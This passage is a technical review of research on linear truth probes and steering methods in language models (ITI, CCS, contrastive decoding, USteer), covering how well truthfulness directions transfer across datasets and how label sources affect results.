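How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. These probes seem to have learned whether the city and the country belong together, and in a negated statement, a correct match makes the statement false. The problem disappeared by the middle layers.

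Even the text around a statement changes the probe direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the city statements, the probe directions were almost at right angles to those learned from the bare statements. Instructions with different wording gave directions similar to one another. A direction learned from bare statements may therefore transfer poorly to prompts that ask a question.

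### From one dataset to 41

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about TruthfulQA. A linear probe separates activations for true answers from activations for false ones with a flat boundary called a hyperplane, and a universal hyperplane would work for every dataset. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained probes on LLaMA-2-7B-chat using TruthfulQA and tested them on eight other datasets, covering short factual questions, summaries and choosing a sensible ending to a text. Half the answers were false, so guessing would score 50%.

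A logistic probe classified 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged only 54.4% on the other datasets. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 50.7% for a probe based on the difference of means, the kind of direction ITI uses. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% accuracy.

Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task, excluding the eight test datasets and their three kinds of task. In a final comparison, they added training examples from the test datasets.

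| Training data | Probe | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | Logistic | 60.4 | 54.7 | 54.4 |
| | Difference of means | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | Logistic | 63.9 | 71.4 | 69.2 |
| | Difference of means | 58.5 | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| All 49 datasets | Logistic | 67.3 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| | Difference of means | 58.6 | 72.0 | 71.6 |

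Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks, while adding examples from the same datasets made little difference. Ten examples per dataset, or 410 in all, did about as well as 800 per dataset. The researchers suggest that a linear probe needs little data. The kind of data also matters. If true answers in one dataset tend to be longer, length will still look like a good clue after another thousand examples from it, but less so after adding examples from a dataset without this pattern.

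The scores for Natural Questions and TriviaQA don't strictly measure performance on new tasks, because the 41 datasets include versions of both with the answers rewritten as full sentences. But leaving out the three question-answering datasets barely changes the average, and the difference-of-means probe still scored 70.2% on the other five. GPT-4 also wrote many of the false answers used in training and testing, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise answers it made up.

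The poor scores of the TruthfulQA probes may exaggerate the problem for steering, which uses a probe's direction but not its cut-off. Both kinds of probe classify an answer as true if $\theta^\top h \ge 0$, where *h* is the activation and θ the direction. If all activations from TriviaQA lay further along θ than those from TruthfulQA, the probe could classify every TriviaQA answer as true and score 50%, even if the true answers lay further along than the false ones. AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, would have shown whether the direction still ranked true answers above false ones.

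### Signals tied to a skill

Liu and colleagues gave the model finished answers to classify. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) instead trained probes to detect errors in answers the model had written itself. They used ten datasets, including TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA but not TruthfulQA. The probes used activations at the tokens containing the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based only on the model's confidence in those tokens.

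Most probes still did better than chance on other datasets, but they rarely beat the confidence score. The exceptions were datasets that require similar skills. For example, probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, and among several tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truth. Their measure of transfer was lenient, because it also counted a probe as successful if it consistently ranked wrong answers above right ones, and steering along that probe's direction would push the model towards errors.

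Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but not between these and biology or maths. The directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, because two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 would still have a good deal in common.

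Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on six of their seven datasets and tested it on the remaining one. It did much worse than a probe trained on the target dataset, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. Part of the disagreement is that Liu and colleagues emphasize the comparison with chance, while Azizian and colleagues emphasize the comparison with a probe trained on the target dataset. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a logistic probe trained on other tasks also scored 10 points lower than one that had seen the target datasets. Six training datasets are also far fewer than the 41 Liu and colleagues used, and classifying the model's own answers may be harder, since the right and wrong ones both had a high enough probability to be generated.

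Difficulty also limits transfer. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on one-step sums classified simple city statements with an AUROC of 0.96, so some signals do transfer between skills. But a probe trained on counting how many of two cities are in a country reached only 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Longer lists also make longer statements, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

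These results are fairly encouraging for closed-book questions, because TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA seem to share much of the signal that separates true answers from false ones. TruthfulQA is the exception, and most steering methods take their labels from it.

### Truth neurons

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons* (not the ITI group), looked for single neurons that matter for truth, a neuron being one number in the network's activations. They gave six instruction-tuned models TruthfulQA questions with two answers marked A and B. For each neuron, they estimated its contribution to the probability *f* of a letter by moving its value gradually from a baseline $n_0$ to its actual value *n* and adding up the effect:

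$$\mathrm{Attr}(n) = (n - n_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(n_0 + t\,(n - n_0)\big)}{\partial n}\,dt$$

A truth neuron contributes more to the letter of the right answer than to the letter of the wrong one, consistently across questions. The models were then tested again with these neurons set to zero, on two-choice versions of TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and on MMLU with its usual four choices.

| Model | Truth neurons | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
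|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct (12B) | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4 | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

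Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed TruthfulQA scores by less than a point. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons encode truthfulness in general, because zeroing them lowered accuracy on TriviaQA in all six models and on MMLU in five.

However, these neurons might only help a model turn its choice into "A" or "B", which would give much the same results because every test asked for a letter. Removing 655 neurons from OLMo-2-7B seems to have caused general damage, since its accuracy fell almost to chance on MMLU and had been at chance on TruthfulQA even before the removal. Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence for the claim. A model that could no longer match its choice to a letter should score about 50% on TruthfulQA, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.3% after the removal, which suggests a bias toward the myths. The random-neuron check covered only TruthfulQA, so it doesn't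 show how specific the losses on the other two datasets are to these neurons.

### Truth, misconceptions or caution

A difference of means contains everything that distinguishes true answers from false ones in the dataset. On TruthfulQA, that could include truth itself, the rejection of a popular belief, and a cautious style. Some answers are labeled true because they are cautious. For example, one question asks for a belief that people find controversial. The answer marked true is "I have no comment", and those marked false include the belief that the world is flat.

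Suppose, as a simplification, that these three qualities are independent directions in the model, and that true and false TruthfulQA answers differ by 1 unit in truth, 2 in rejecting popular beliefs and 2 in caution. The combined difference is (1, 2, 2), which has a length of 3. A steering shift of length 6 would add only 2 units of truth, along with 4 units of each of the others. If true and false trivia answers differ only in truth, their difference is (1, 0, 0), and its cosine with the TruthfulQA direction is just 1/3. (The numbers are invented, but they show how a direction can be excellent at home and still transfer poorly.)

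The three possibilities lead to different predictions for TriviaQA:

| Main content of the direction | Probe on TriviaQA answers | Ranking a true and a false answer | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Well above chance | Better, if the model has the fact | More correct answers without more refusals |
| Avoidance of misconceptions | Near chance, unless the false answer is a popular mistake | Little change | Little change, or losses when the famous name is right |
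| Caution | Near chance, because a bare name is neither cautious nor bold | Little change | More refusals, with fewer false answers and fewer correct ones |

The TruthfulQA probes of Liu and colleagues scored 54.7% and 50.4% on TriviaQA, which is evidence against the probes having mainly captured truth, subject to the problem with the cut-off. The large gains of TruthX and LoFiT on TruthfulQA also almost disappeared on TriviaQA, which is consistent with this. But that is weak evidence by itself, because even directions learned from TriviaQA's own labels barely helped in the LITO tests.

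Results on Natural Questions suggest that misconceptions matter. A logistic probe trained on data that include the test datasets does better on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions (74.5% against 67.3%), but one trained only on TruthfulQA does better on Natural Questions (60.4% against 54.7%). TruthX and LoFiT also gained more on Natural Questions, where GPT-4's false answers are probably more plausible. If misconceptions explain these results, the truthfulness direction helps a model reject false answers that sound right.

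If ITI makes the model more cautious, that would explain why its written answers are often less informative. But caution can't explain why ITI also raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's TriviaQA score in Chen and colleagues' tests, where a refusal would have counted as wrong. The truth-neuron results also suggest that the model encodes something about truth that is shared across datasets, if the TriviaQA losses don't come only from damage to its ability to answer by letter.

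A mixture of factors explains these results better than any single factor, and truth is a fairly small part of the mixture. Comparing directions learned from answers that are equally cautious and equally long would help measure how much truth contributes.

### Why a good probe can steer badly

A probe only has to find some pattern that goes with truth. Steering also requires later layers to use that pattern when they compute the output. Marks and Tegmark tested both on LLaMA-2-13B, with prompts in which the model labels Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE. They added each probe's direction to the activations of a false statement, scaled so that the probe itself would see the average false statement become an average true one. With *D* as the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect is

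$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

It is 0 if the shift does nothing and 1 if the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does genuine ones.

| Statements used to find the direction | Logistic probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
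| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The logistic and difference-of-means probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but steering the model along their directions had very different effects. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate but the steering weaker. In the 70B model, the two directions had much more similar effects.

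A small example shows why the best classifier can point the wrong way. Suppose that true and false activations differ by (1, 0) on average, so that truth affects only the first number. Both numbers also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A probe that uses the first number alone is right 69% of the time. The second number says nothing about truth, but it reveals most of the unrelated variation in the first, so subtracting 0.9 times the second raises accuracy to 87%. In general, the best linear probe points along

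$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})$$

where Σ is the covariance within each group. Here that direction is (1, −0.9), about 42 degrees away from the difference of means. Steering along it would lower the second number nearly as much as it raised the first, for no benefit. ITI's preference for mean differences fits this explanation.

The opposite mistake is to infer what a direction means from successful steering on one dataset. In the last row of the table, a direction learned from the difference between likely and unlikely text, without any factual labels, steered the model well. True Spanish translations are also probable text, so on this dataset a direction for probable text can be mistaken for a direction for truth.

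Marks and Tegmark's shift made the model call a false statement true, whereas ITI needs the shift to make the model write something true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how the two could be linked. In its one-layer toy model, true statements tend to appear together, so representing whether the text so far is true helps the model predict what comes next. A shift towards "true" might then work by making a model continue as if the text so far were reliable. For trivia questions, though, the same vector would have to favour a different name each time.

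A probe can also improve answers without steering. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and used a probe to pick the one most likely to be correct. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this helped little on questions the model usually got right, but it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer. They trained the probe on labelled TriviaQA answers, and the method requires 30 attempts at every question. They present it as a diagnostic tool rather than a way to reduce errors.

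## What do the labels buy?

ITI uses labels to pick attention heads, find a direction in each, and choose the number of heads and the intervention strength. Li and colleagues tried several kinds of direction in LLaMA-7B and kept the rest of the method the same, so their results show how much labels help in finding the direction.

### The same shift in different directions

| Direction | Best α | True\*Info | Ranking accuracy | KL divergence |
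|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.5 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 25.8 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 26.2 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3 | 28.8 | 0.27 |

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the original ones. Li and colleagues searched for the best α separately for each direction.

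Even with good heads, a shift of 20 standard deviations along a random direction barely changes the score, so the method also needs a good direction.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction without knowing which answers are true. It needs pairs of answers of which exactly one is true. For activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ from such a pair, it trains a probe *p* to minimise

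$$\big(p(x_1) + p(x_2) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x_1),\, p(x_2)\big)^2$$

The first term of the loss is small if the two probabilities of being true add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe for assigning 50% to everything. A probe that gives the pair 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. But the pair 0.1 and 0.9 also has a loss of 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means true. Li and colleagues used labels to identify the true end.

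Their test also depended on labels to form the answer pairs. Each pair had one true and one false answer from TruthfulQA, so someone had already checked both, and CCS lacked only the information about which answer was true.

That information seems to add little when it is used to train a classifier. Probe weights, which use it, scored only 1.4 points higher than CCS. The largest gap in the table, 7.5 points, is between the probe weights and the difference of means, which are computed from the same labels. How a method used the labels therefore mattered more here than whether it had them. The difference of means also moved the model's predictions more than four times as far as the probe weights did, and Li and colleagues note that it tolerates stronger shifts.

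The size of that last step is uncertain. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.0495 over five runs for the True\*Info score of the difference of means. This must be a fraction, or about 5 points, because a single question is worth 0.12 points. The 7.5-point gap is therefore only about one and a half standard deviations. Ranking accuracy varied much less, by about 0.4 points, and on that measure the difference of means beat the probe weights by 1.8 points.

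The comparison leaves out a useful test, in which CCS sorts the answers into two groups and the direction is the difference between the groups' averages. If this direction scored close to 42.3%, most of the benefit would come from averaging, and the direction would need labels only for its sign.

### A few dozen questions are enough

The model's truthfulness soon levelled off as Li and colleagues added training questions from TruthfulQA. The direction in LLaMA-7B's best head also quickly became similar to the one from the full dataset. ITI scored 43.5% with 5% of the questions (about 41 questions, or roughly 300 labelled answers) and, in a slightly different test, 42.3% with half the questions.

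So few are enough because an average settles down quickly. Suppose that a head's activations vary equally in all 128 of its dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true and false averages are a distance *d* apart. With $n_+$ true and $n_-$ false answers, the cosine between the estimated direction and the correct one is roughly

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 128\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)}}$$

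If *d* is 2, the 300 answers give a cosine of about 0.84, and half the dataset, with ten times as many, gives 0.98. (Real activations vary more along some axes than others, and several answers to one question are not independent, so these figures are only a guide.)

More labels of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the same direction. If true and false TruthfulQA answers differ partly in caution, a larger sample will also give a more precise estimate of the difference in caution. For transfer, the variety of the training data matters more than the number of labels, as the probes trained on 41 datasets showed.

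### The same labels in a prompt or in the weights

Li and colleagues also compared ITI with two other uses of the labels, giving each method 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. Few-shot prompting puts the examples in the prompt before the question. Supervised fine-tuning changes all the model's weights to make true answers more probable and false ones less probable. To keep the fine-tuned model from drifting too far from the original, they alternated this training with training on ordinary web text.

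| Method | True\*Info | True answers | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting with ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

Used separately, the three methods gave similar shares of true answers. Practically all of the true answers from prompting were also informative, while fine-tuning lost 11 points to answers that were true but uninformative. Prompting was also the only method that clearly improved the ranking of the listed answers, and adding ITI to it left that score unchanged. ITI added 1.9 points of True\*Info to prompting, which is small compared with its variation between runs.

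The comparison may slightly favour prompting. According to an appendix, the prompt contained 10% of the samples, although the main text gives 5% for all methods. Prompting also takes more compute, since the model must process dozens of examples with every question, whereas ITI's shift can be built into the model's biases. Still, prompting is the simplest use of the labels, and it worked best on this dataset with this old base model.

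### Contrasting with a model trained to be wrong

Contrastive decoding can use labels too. Zhang, Cui and colleagues introduced induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD) in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (2023). ICD contrasts a model with a copy fine-tuned to give false answers. For TruthfulQA, the copy is trained on 10,000 questions with false answers from HaluEval. The questions come from HotpotQA, which supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to judge the model's own output.

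*HICD* (2025), a related method, creates its weaker model by dispersing the original model's attention and uses the same formula as O'Brien and Lewis. Suppose the original model gives Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.40 as the capital of Washington State, and the weaker model gives them 0.70 and 0.10. With a contrast strength β of 1, the result is 0.82 for Olympia and 0.18 for Seattle. Contrasting with a model that has learned to favour plausible errors should work better than contrasting with an early layer that spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary.

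On TruthfulQA, ICD raised MC1 by 8 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat and by 20 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues report that the models generalised to other tasks as well as before. However, when the prompt contained altered facts, ICD made Llama-2-7B-Chat much less likely to use them.

The false answers may not be essential. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, trained the second model on correct answers instead. They had GPT-4o expand each answer into a full sentence, marked the words that contained the answer, and trained on 9,196 such sentences with a changed loss. In the formula they print, ordinary tokens have a weight of 1 and the answer's tokens have a small weight, here called γ. The second model then learns to write the sentence around an answer but learns little about the answer itself. (Guo and colleagues describe this as penalising correct answers, but the formula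 only reduces their weight.)

| Second model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-7B-Chat alone) | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| DHI with γ = 0 | 39.5 | 68.7 | 41.2 |
| DHI with γ = 0.05 | 41.9 | 72.6 | 45.0 |
| DHI with γ = 0.20 | 40.2 | 69.0 | 42.0 |

At γ = 0, the loss does not train the second model to make errors, and Guo and colleagues say that it then behaves like a standard language model. Contrasting with this model still produces 13.1 points of the 16.9-point gain in MC3. One likely reason is that the second model started from the base version of Llama-2-7B, so the contrast amplifies whatever chat training added, perhaps including a reluctance to repeat myths. Contrasting with the untouched base model would show how much the extra training contributes.

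The advantage over ICD is also doubtful. Guo and colleagues list an MC1 of 40.5% for ICD, but *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) lists 46.3%. The higher figure fits the 8-point gain in the original ICD work and exceeds DHI's best score. On biographies, DHI had a FActScore of 68.1, compared with 66.3 for ICD and 63.8 for the chat model. But the training data for that test were 3,500 biographies that ChatGPT had altered to include errors, so the method did use known falsehoods.

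### Steering without truth labels

RepE, which replaces labels with pairs of truthful and untruthful prompts, gained less than one point on each of the four datasets in the LITO tests, even with the best strength chosen in hindsight.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, proposed using the model's own confidence instead. Their method, USteer, applies the output map to an activation in one of the upper layers and finds the token that currently scores highest. With *z* as the activation after normalisation and *w* as the vector that the output map uses for that token, the confidence score is

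$$g(z) = \frac{(w^\top z)^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

This is high when *z* points in nearly the same direction as *w*. USteer then moves the original activation *x* a fixed distance in the direction that raises the score fastest:

$$x \;\to\; x + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x g}{\lVert \nabla_x g \rVert}$$

For example, let *w* be (1, 0) and let the activation be (0.6, 0.8), ignoring the normalisation. The score is 0.36. A step of 0.3 in the steepest direction, (0.8, −0.6), leads to (0.84, 0.62) and raises the score to about 0.65.

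USteer thus pushes the model towards the token that an upper layer already ranks highest. DoLa does nearly the reverse by lowering the scores of tokens that have high probability at an earlier layer. The two methods use different layers (USteer used the last three intermediate layers in the smaller model and the last eight in the larger), so they don't strictly conflict. But together they make it harder to believe that one simple rule about late layers identifies the right answer.

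Liu and colleagues tested on four reasoning datasets, CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, GSM8K and AQuA, with a total of 3,023 questions. The table gives the gain in percentage points over ordinary decoding, pooled over all questions. The Qwen figures come from weighting the published scores by dataset size.

| Method | Truth labels needed to build it | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
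| USteer | No | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| DoLa | No | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| ITI | Yes | +2.1 | +0.6 |
| TruthX | Yes | +1.3 | +0.4 |

In the Llama model, USteer answered about 17 more questions correctly than ITI. That is too few to show that steering by confidence works better than steering by truth labels, but the labels showed no advantage on these tasks in this test. USteer improved accuracy most on StrategyQA, from 58.5% to 63.3% in the Llama model and from 68.6% to 70.7% in Qwen. StrategyQA had only 229 questions, so the gain in Qwen amounts to 5 more correct answers.

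USteer still needs known answers for tuning. Liu and colleagues chose α on a validation set for each dataset, and the values ranged from 0.03 to 0.3 for the Llama model. They also warn that the method can reinforce confident errors. Accuracy rose by 14.4 points on the least confident 5% of the Llama model's answers, far more than overall. TruthfulQA is therefore an unpromising dataset for USteer, because its false answers are popular beliefs that a model may state with high confidence. Identifying them as false requires an outside source.

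### Labels from the target dataset

Weak transfer from TruthfulQA would matter less if labels from the target dataset solved the problem. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) tested this on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. They had the model answer questions, compared its answers with the references, and computed directions from the activations for correct and incorrect answers. A program can check the answers, so labeling takes almost no work once a dataset has references. They did the same for TruthfulQA, where the model chose between two listed answers.

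| Intervention | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 66 |
| Instruction to answer correctly | 52 | 73 |
| Shift along probe weights | 50 | 68 |
| Shift along the difference of means | 47 | 68 |
| Shift along the main axis of the correct answers | 38 | 69 |
| Shift along the main axis of the differences | 43 | 61 |
| Removal of the difference of means | 51 | 63 |

None of the five label-based methods helped on TriviaQA, even though the layer and strength were chosen on a validation set. The margins of error are about 10 points, so small gains or losses could be due to chance. On TruthfulQA, a plain instruction, which needs no labels, did better than every direction.

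When the labels mark whether the model got a question right, the correct and incorrect answers belong to different questions. The average difference between them therefore includes everything that separates easy questions from hard ones, such as how famous the subject is. A shift that makes a hard question resemble an easy one would not give the model the missing answer. TruthfulQA's labels largely avoid this problem because each question has both true and false answers, so the topic mostly cancels out.

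The LITO tests are less limited by small samples and support the same conclusion. ITI with labels from the target dataset gained 2.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.7 on TriviaQA in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Chen and colleagues found gains of 1.7 and 2.1 points for the same model with directions transferred from TruthfulQA. The metrics differ (TA in one case and exact match in the other), so the exact order means little, but target labels have no clear advantage. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the difference of means lost 5 points with target labels, and ITI lost 8.6 points of True\*Info with labels from TruthfulQA.

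Probes improve a great deal when their training data include the target dataset, but they only have to classify finished answers, while a fixed shift has to help the model produce thousands of different names.

Target labels do help when there are only a few possible answers. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) built ITI separately for each task from pairs of correct and incorrect responses. The three datasets below test reasoning with yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) or a choice between listed options (COPA and WinoGrande).

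| Model | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 70.5 → 74.1 | 70.8 → 77.2 | 50.9 → 52.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 86.6 → 86.8 | 77.4 → 88.4 | 67.3 → 68.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.4 → 87.4 | 89.0 → 90.8 | 63.6 → 65.6 |

Feng and colleagues also show how such a gain can arise. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, scaling a single number in the output of one attention head raised accuracy on BoolQ from 70.5% to 74.5%. In their example, where the right answer was "yes", the change made "yes" more probable and "no" less probable. If a model answers "no" too often, a constant push towards "yes" will raise its accuracy without improving its knowledge. This could explain some of ITI's gain on BoolQ in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and why the two newer models, which already scored above 86%, gained almost nothing there. A constant push towards one answer could not raise accuracy on TriviaQA in this way.

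### What the labels cost

Collecting the labels is the smallest burden. ITI needs about 300 labelled answers, and for trivia questions a program can label the model's answers by comparing them with the references. Tuning requires more labels because the best steering strength varies by dataset, even for USteer.

The work also has to be repeated for each new model, since a direction is only meaningful within the activations it was derived from. For ITI, this means running a few hundred labelled answers through the model, training the probes and searching for *K* and α. TruthX needs a new auto-encoder, though one trained on a closely related model may work. ICD is more demanding because it requires a second, fine-tuned model, and both models have to process every token. This roughly doubles the computation if they are the same size.

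The least obvious drawback of using labels is that they tie the method to the dataset's idea of truth. Li and colleagues stress that TruthfulQA doesn't cover everything "truth" can mean, and that their aim was to avoid common misconceptions. Anyone who uses their labels also adopts that aim, even for questions about rivers or football results.

Hu and colleagues compared two sources of labels on the base model Llama-2-7B. TruthX learns from TruthfulQA, while their own fine-tuning method, F2, uses correct answers and supporting facts from HaluEval.

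| Method | Source of labels | TruthfulQA MC1 | FACTOR news | FACTOR Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | | 24.6 | 72.2 | 58.7 |
| TruthX | TruthfulQA | 50.7 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| F2 | HaluEval | 24.5 | 74.9 | 61.1 |

TruthX doubled the MC1 score but lost 8.5 points on news passages, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. F2 did not improve MC1 but gained 2 to 3 points on both parts of FACTOR. Labels can't explain the whole pattern, because the methods differ in other ways too and TruthX did slightly better than F2 on the Wikipedia passages. Hu and colleagues also report large losses for ITI on FACTOR and list the model as LLaMA-7B. But these scores match those from the TruthX tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat, so they probably belong to that model and add no new evidence.

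## Do the gains hold for instruction-tuned models under stricter tests?

The largest gains in truthfulness came from models that initially did badly on TruthfulQA, such as Alpaca, whose score ITI doubled from 32.5%. Newer instruction-tuned models start much higher, which leaves fewer errors to correct. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Ao Sun tested whether the older methods still help such models. In that study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary decoding gave answers that were both true and informative to 61% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so for 76%.

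### Six controls

Sun compared 15 methods under six controls, each meant to catch a way that a useless method can look useful. For methods that learn from examples, Sun used 512 from HaluEval to keep test questions out of the training data. To check that a result didn't depend on one judge, Sun had both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-235B rate answers, with more than one wording of the instructions. Sun also included settings that anyone can easily change, such as a low temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens, because a method that takes work to build should at least beat them.

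Sun also compared only answers of similar length and, separately, left out refusals, because a method may change how the model talks without making it more accurate. Finally, Sun resampled the questions 10,000 times (a bootstrap) to see how much each score depended on which questions were in the test, and repeated the evaluation with three random seeds, which changed the scores by about 1.3 points either way.

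Sun's study covers TruthfulQA, HaluEval and TriviaQA and lists five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but Sun ran most methods on only one or two of the models. Sun accessed the smallest and largest models through an API and reports only prompting results for them.

### DoLa, two-model contrast and ITI

The only direct test of both families used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 100 TruthfulQA questions. TRACE-LD is a small trained network (an adapter) that adjusts the model's token scores.

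| Method | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 |
| Temperature 0.3 | | | 61 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65 | 67 | 58 |
| Two-model contrast, strength 0.5 | 93 | 61 | 57 |
| ITI, best of three strengths | 68 | 65 | 56 |
| TRACE-LD | 68 | 72 | 60 |
| Self-critique | 75 | 83 | 71 |

DoLa and ITI made little difference in any column. Two-model contrast produced 27 more true answers than greedy decoding, but 2 fewer that were both true and informative.

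Sun then raised the contrast strength from 0.1 to 2. True answers rose from 84% to 93%, while informative ones fell from 76% to 42%, and the share that were both fell from 66% to 40%. Suppose that the large model gives the start of a cautious reply a probability of 0.2 and the small model gives it 0.1, while both give a direct answer 0.4. In O'Brien and Lewis's formula, the cautious reply has a weight of 0.2 × 2^β and the direct answer stays at 0.4. At β = 0.5 the direct answer wins, 0.40 to 0.28. At β = 2 the cautious reply wins, 0.80 to 0.40, although neither model preferred it. (The numbers are invented, and Sun may have used a slightly different formula.)

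The results at the weak end of this range deserve more attention than the paper gives them. At a strength of 0.1, contrast scored 66%, 7 points above greedy decoding and higher than the temperature setting that, according to Sun, no earlier method beat. But the weakest contrast raised true answers from 66% to 84%, twice the gain from the next twentyfold increase in strength. So large a gain from so weak a contrast suggests that something else differed between the runs, perhaps the prompt.

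### What 100 questions can rule out

With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. In a larger test, TRACE-LD and greedy decoding got different verdicts on 160 of the 817 questions. If the verdicts for DoLa and ITI differed from those for greedy decoding as often, the standard error of each gap would be 4.4 points. The table would then be compatible with a true gain of nearly 8 points for DoLa or nearly 6 for ITI, but not with gains of 12 points or more, like those on the old models.

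Sun reports that no method acting on tokens gave a significant improvement on the full set of 817 questions. But the table for that test includes only greedy decoding, a lower temperature, TRACE-LD and self-critique. DoLa, two-model contrast and ITI are also missing from the HaluEval and TriviaQA results, so the study doesn't test how either family transfers.

Sun reimplemented DoLa and ITI because the official code doesn't support Llama-3. Running these versions on an old base model would have shown whether they reproduce the original gains. The study's list of models includes the base version of Llama-3-8B, but no table gives results for it.

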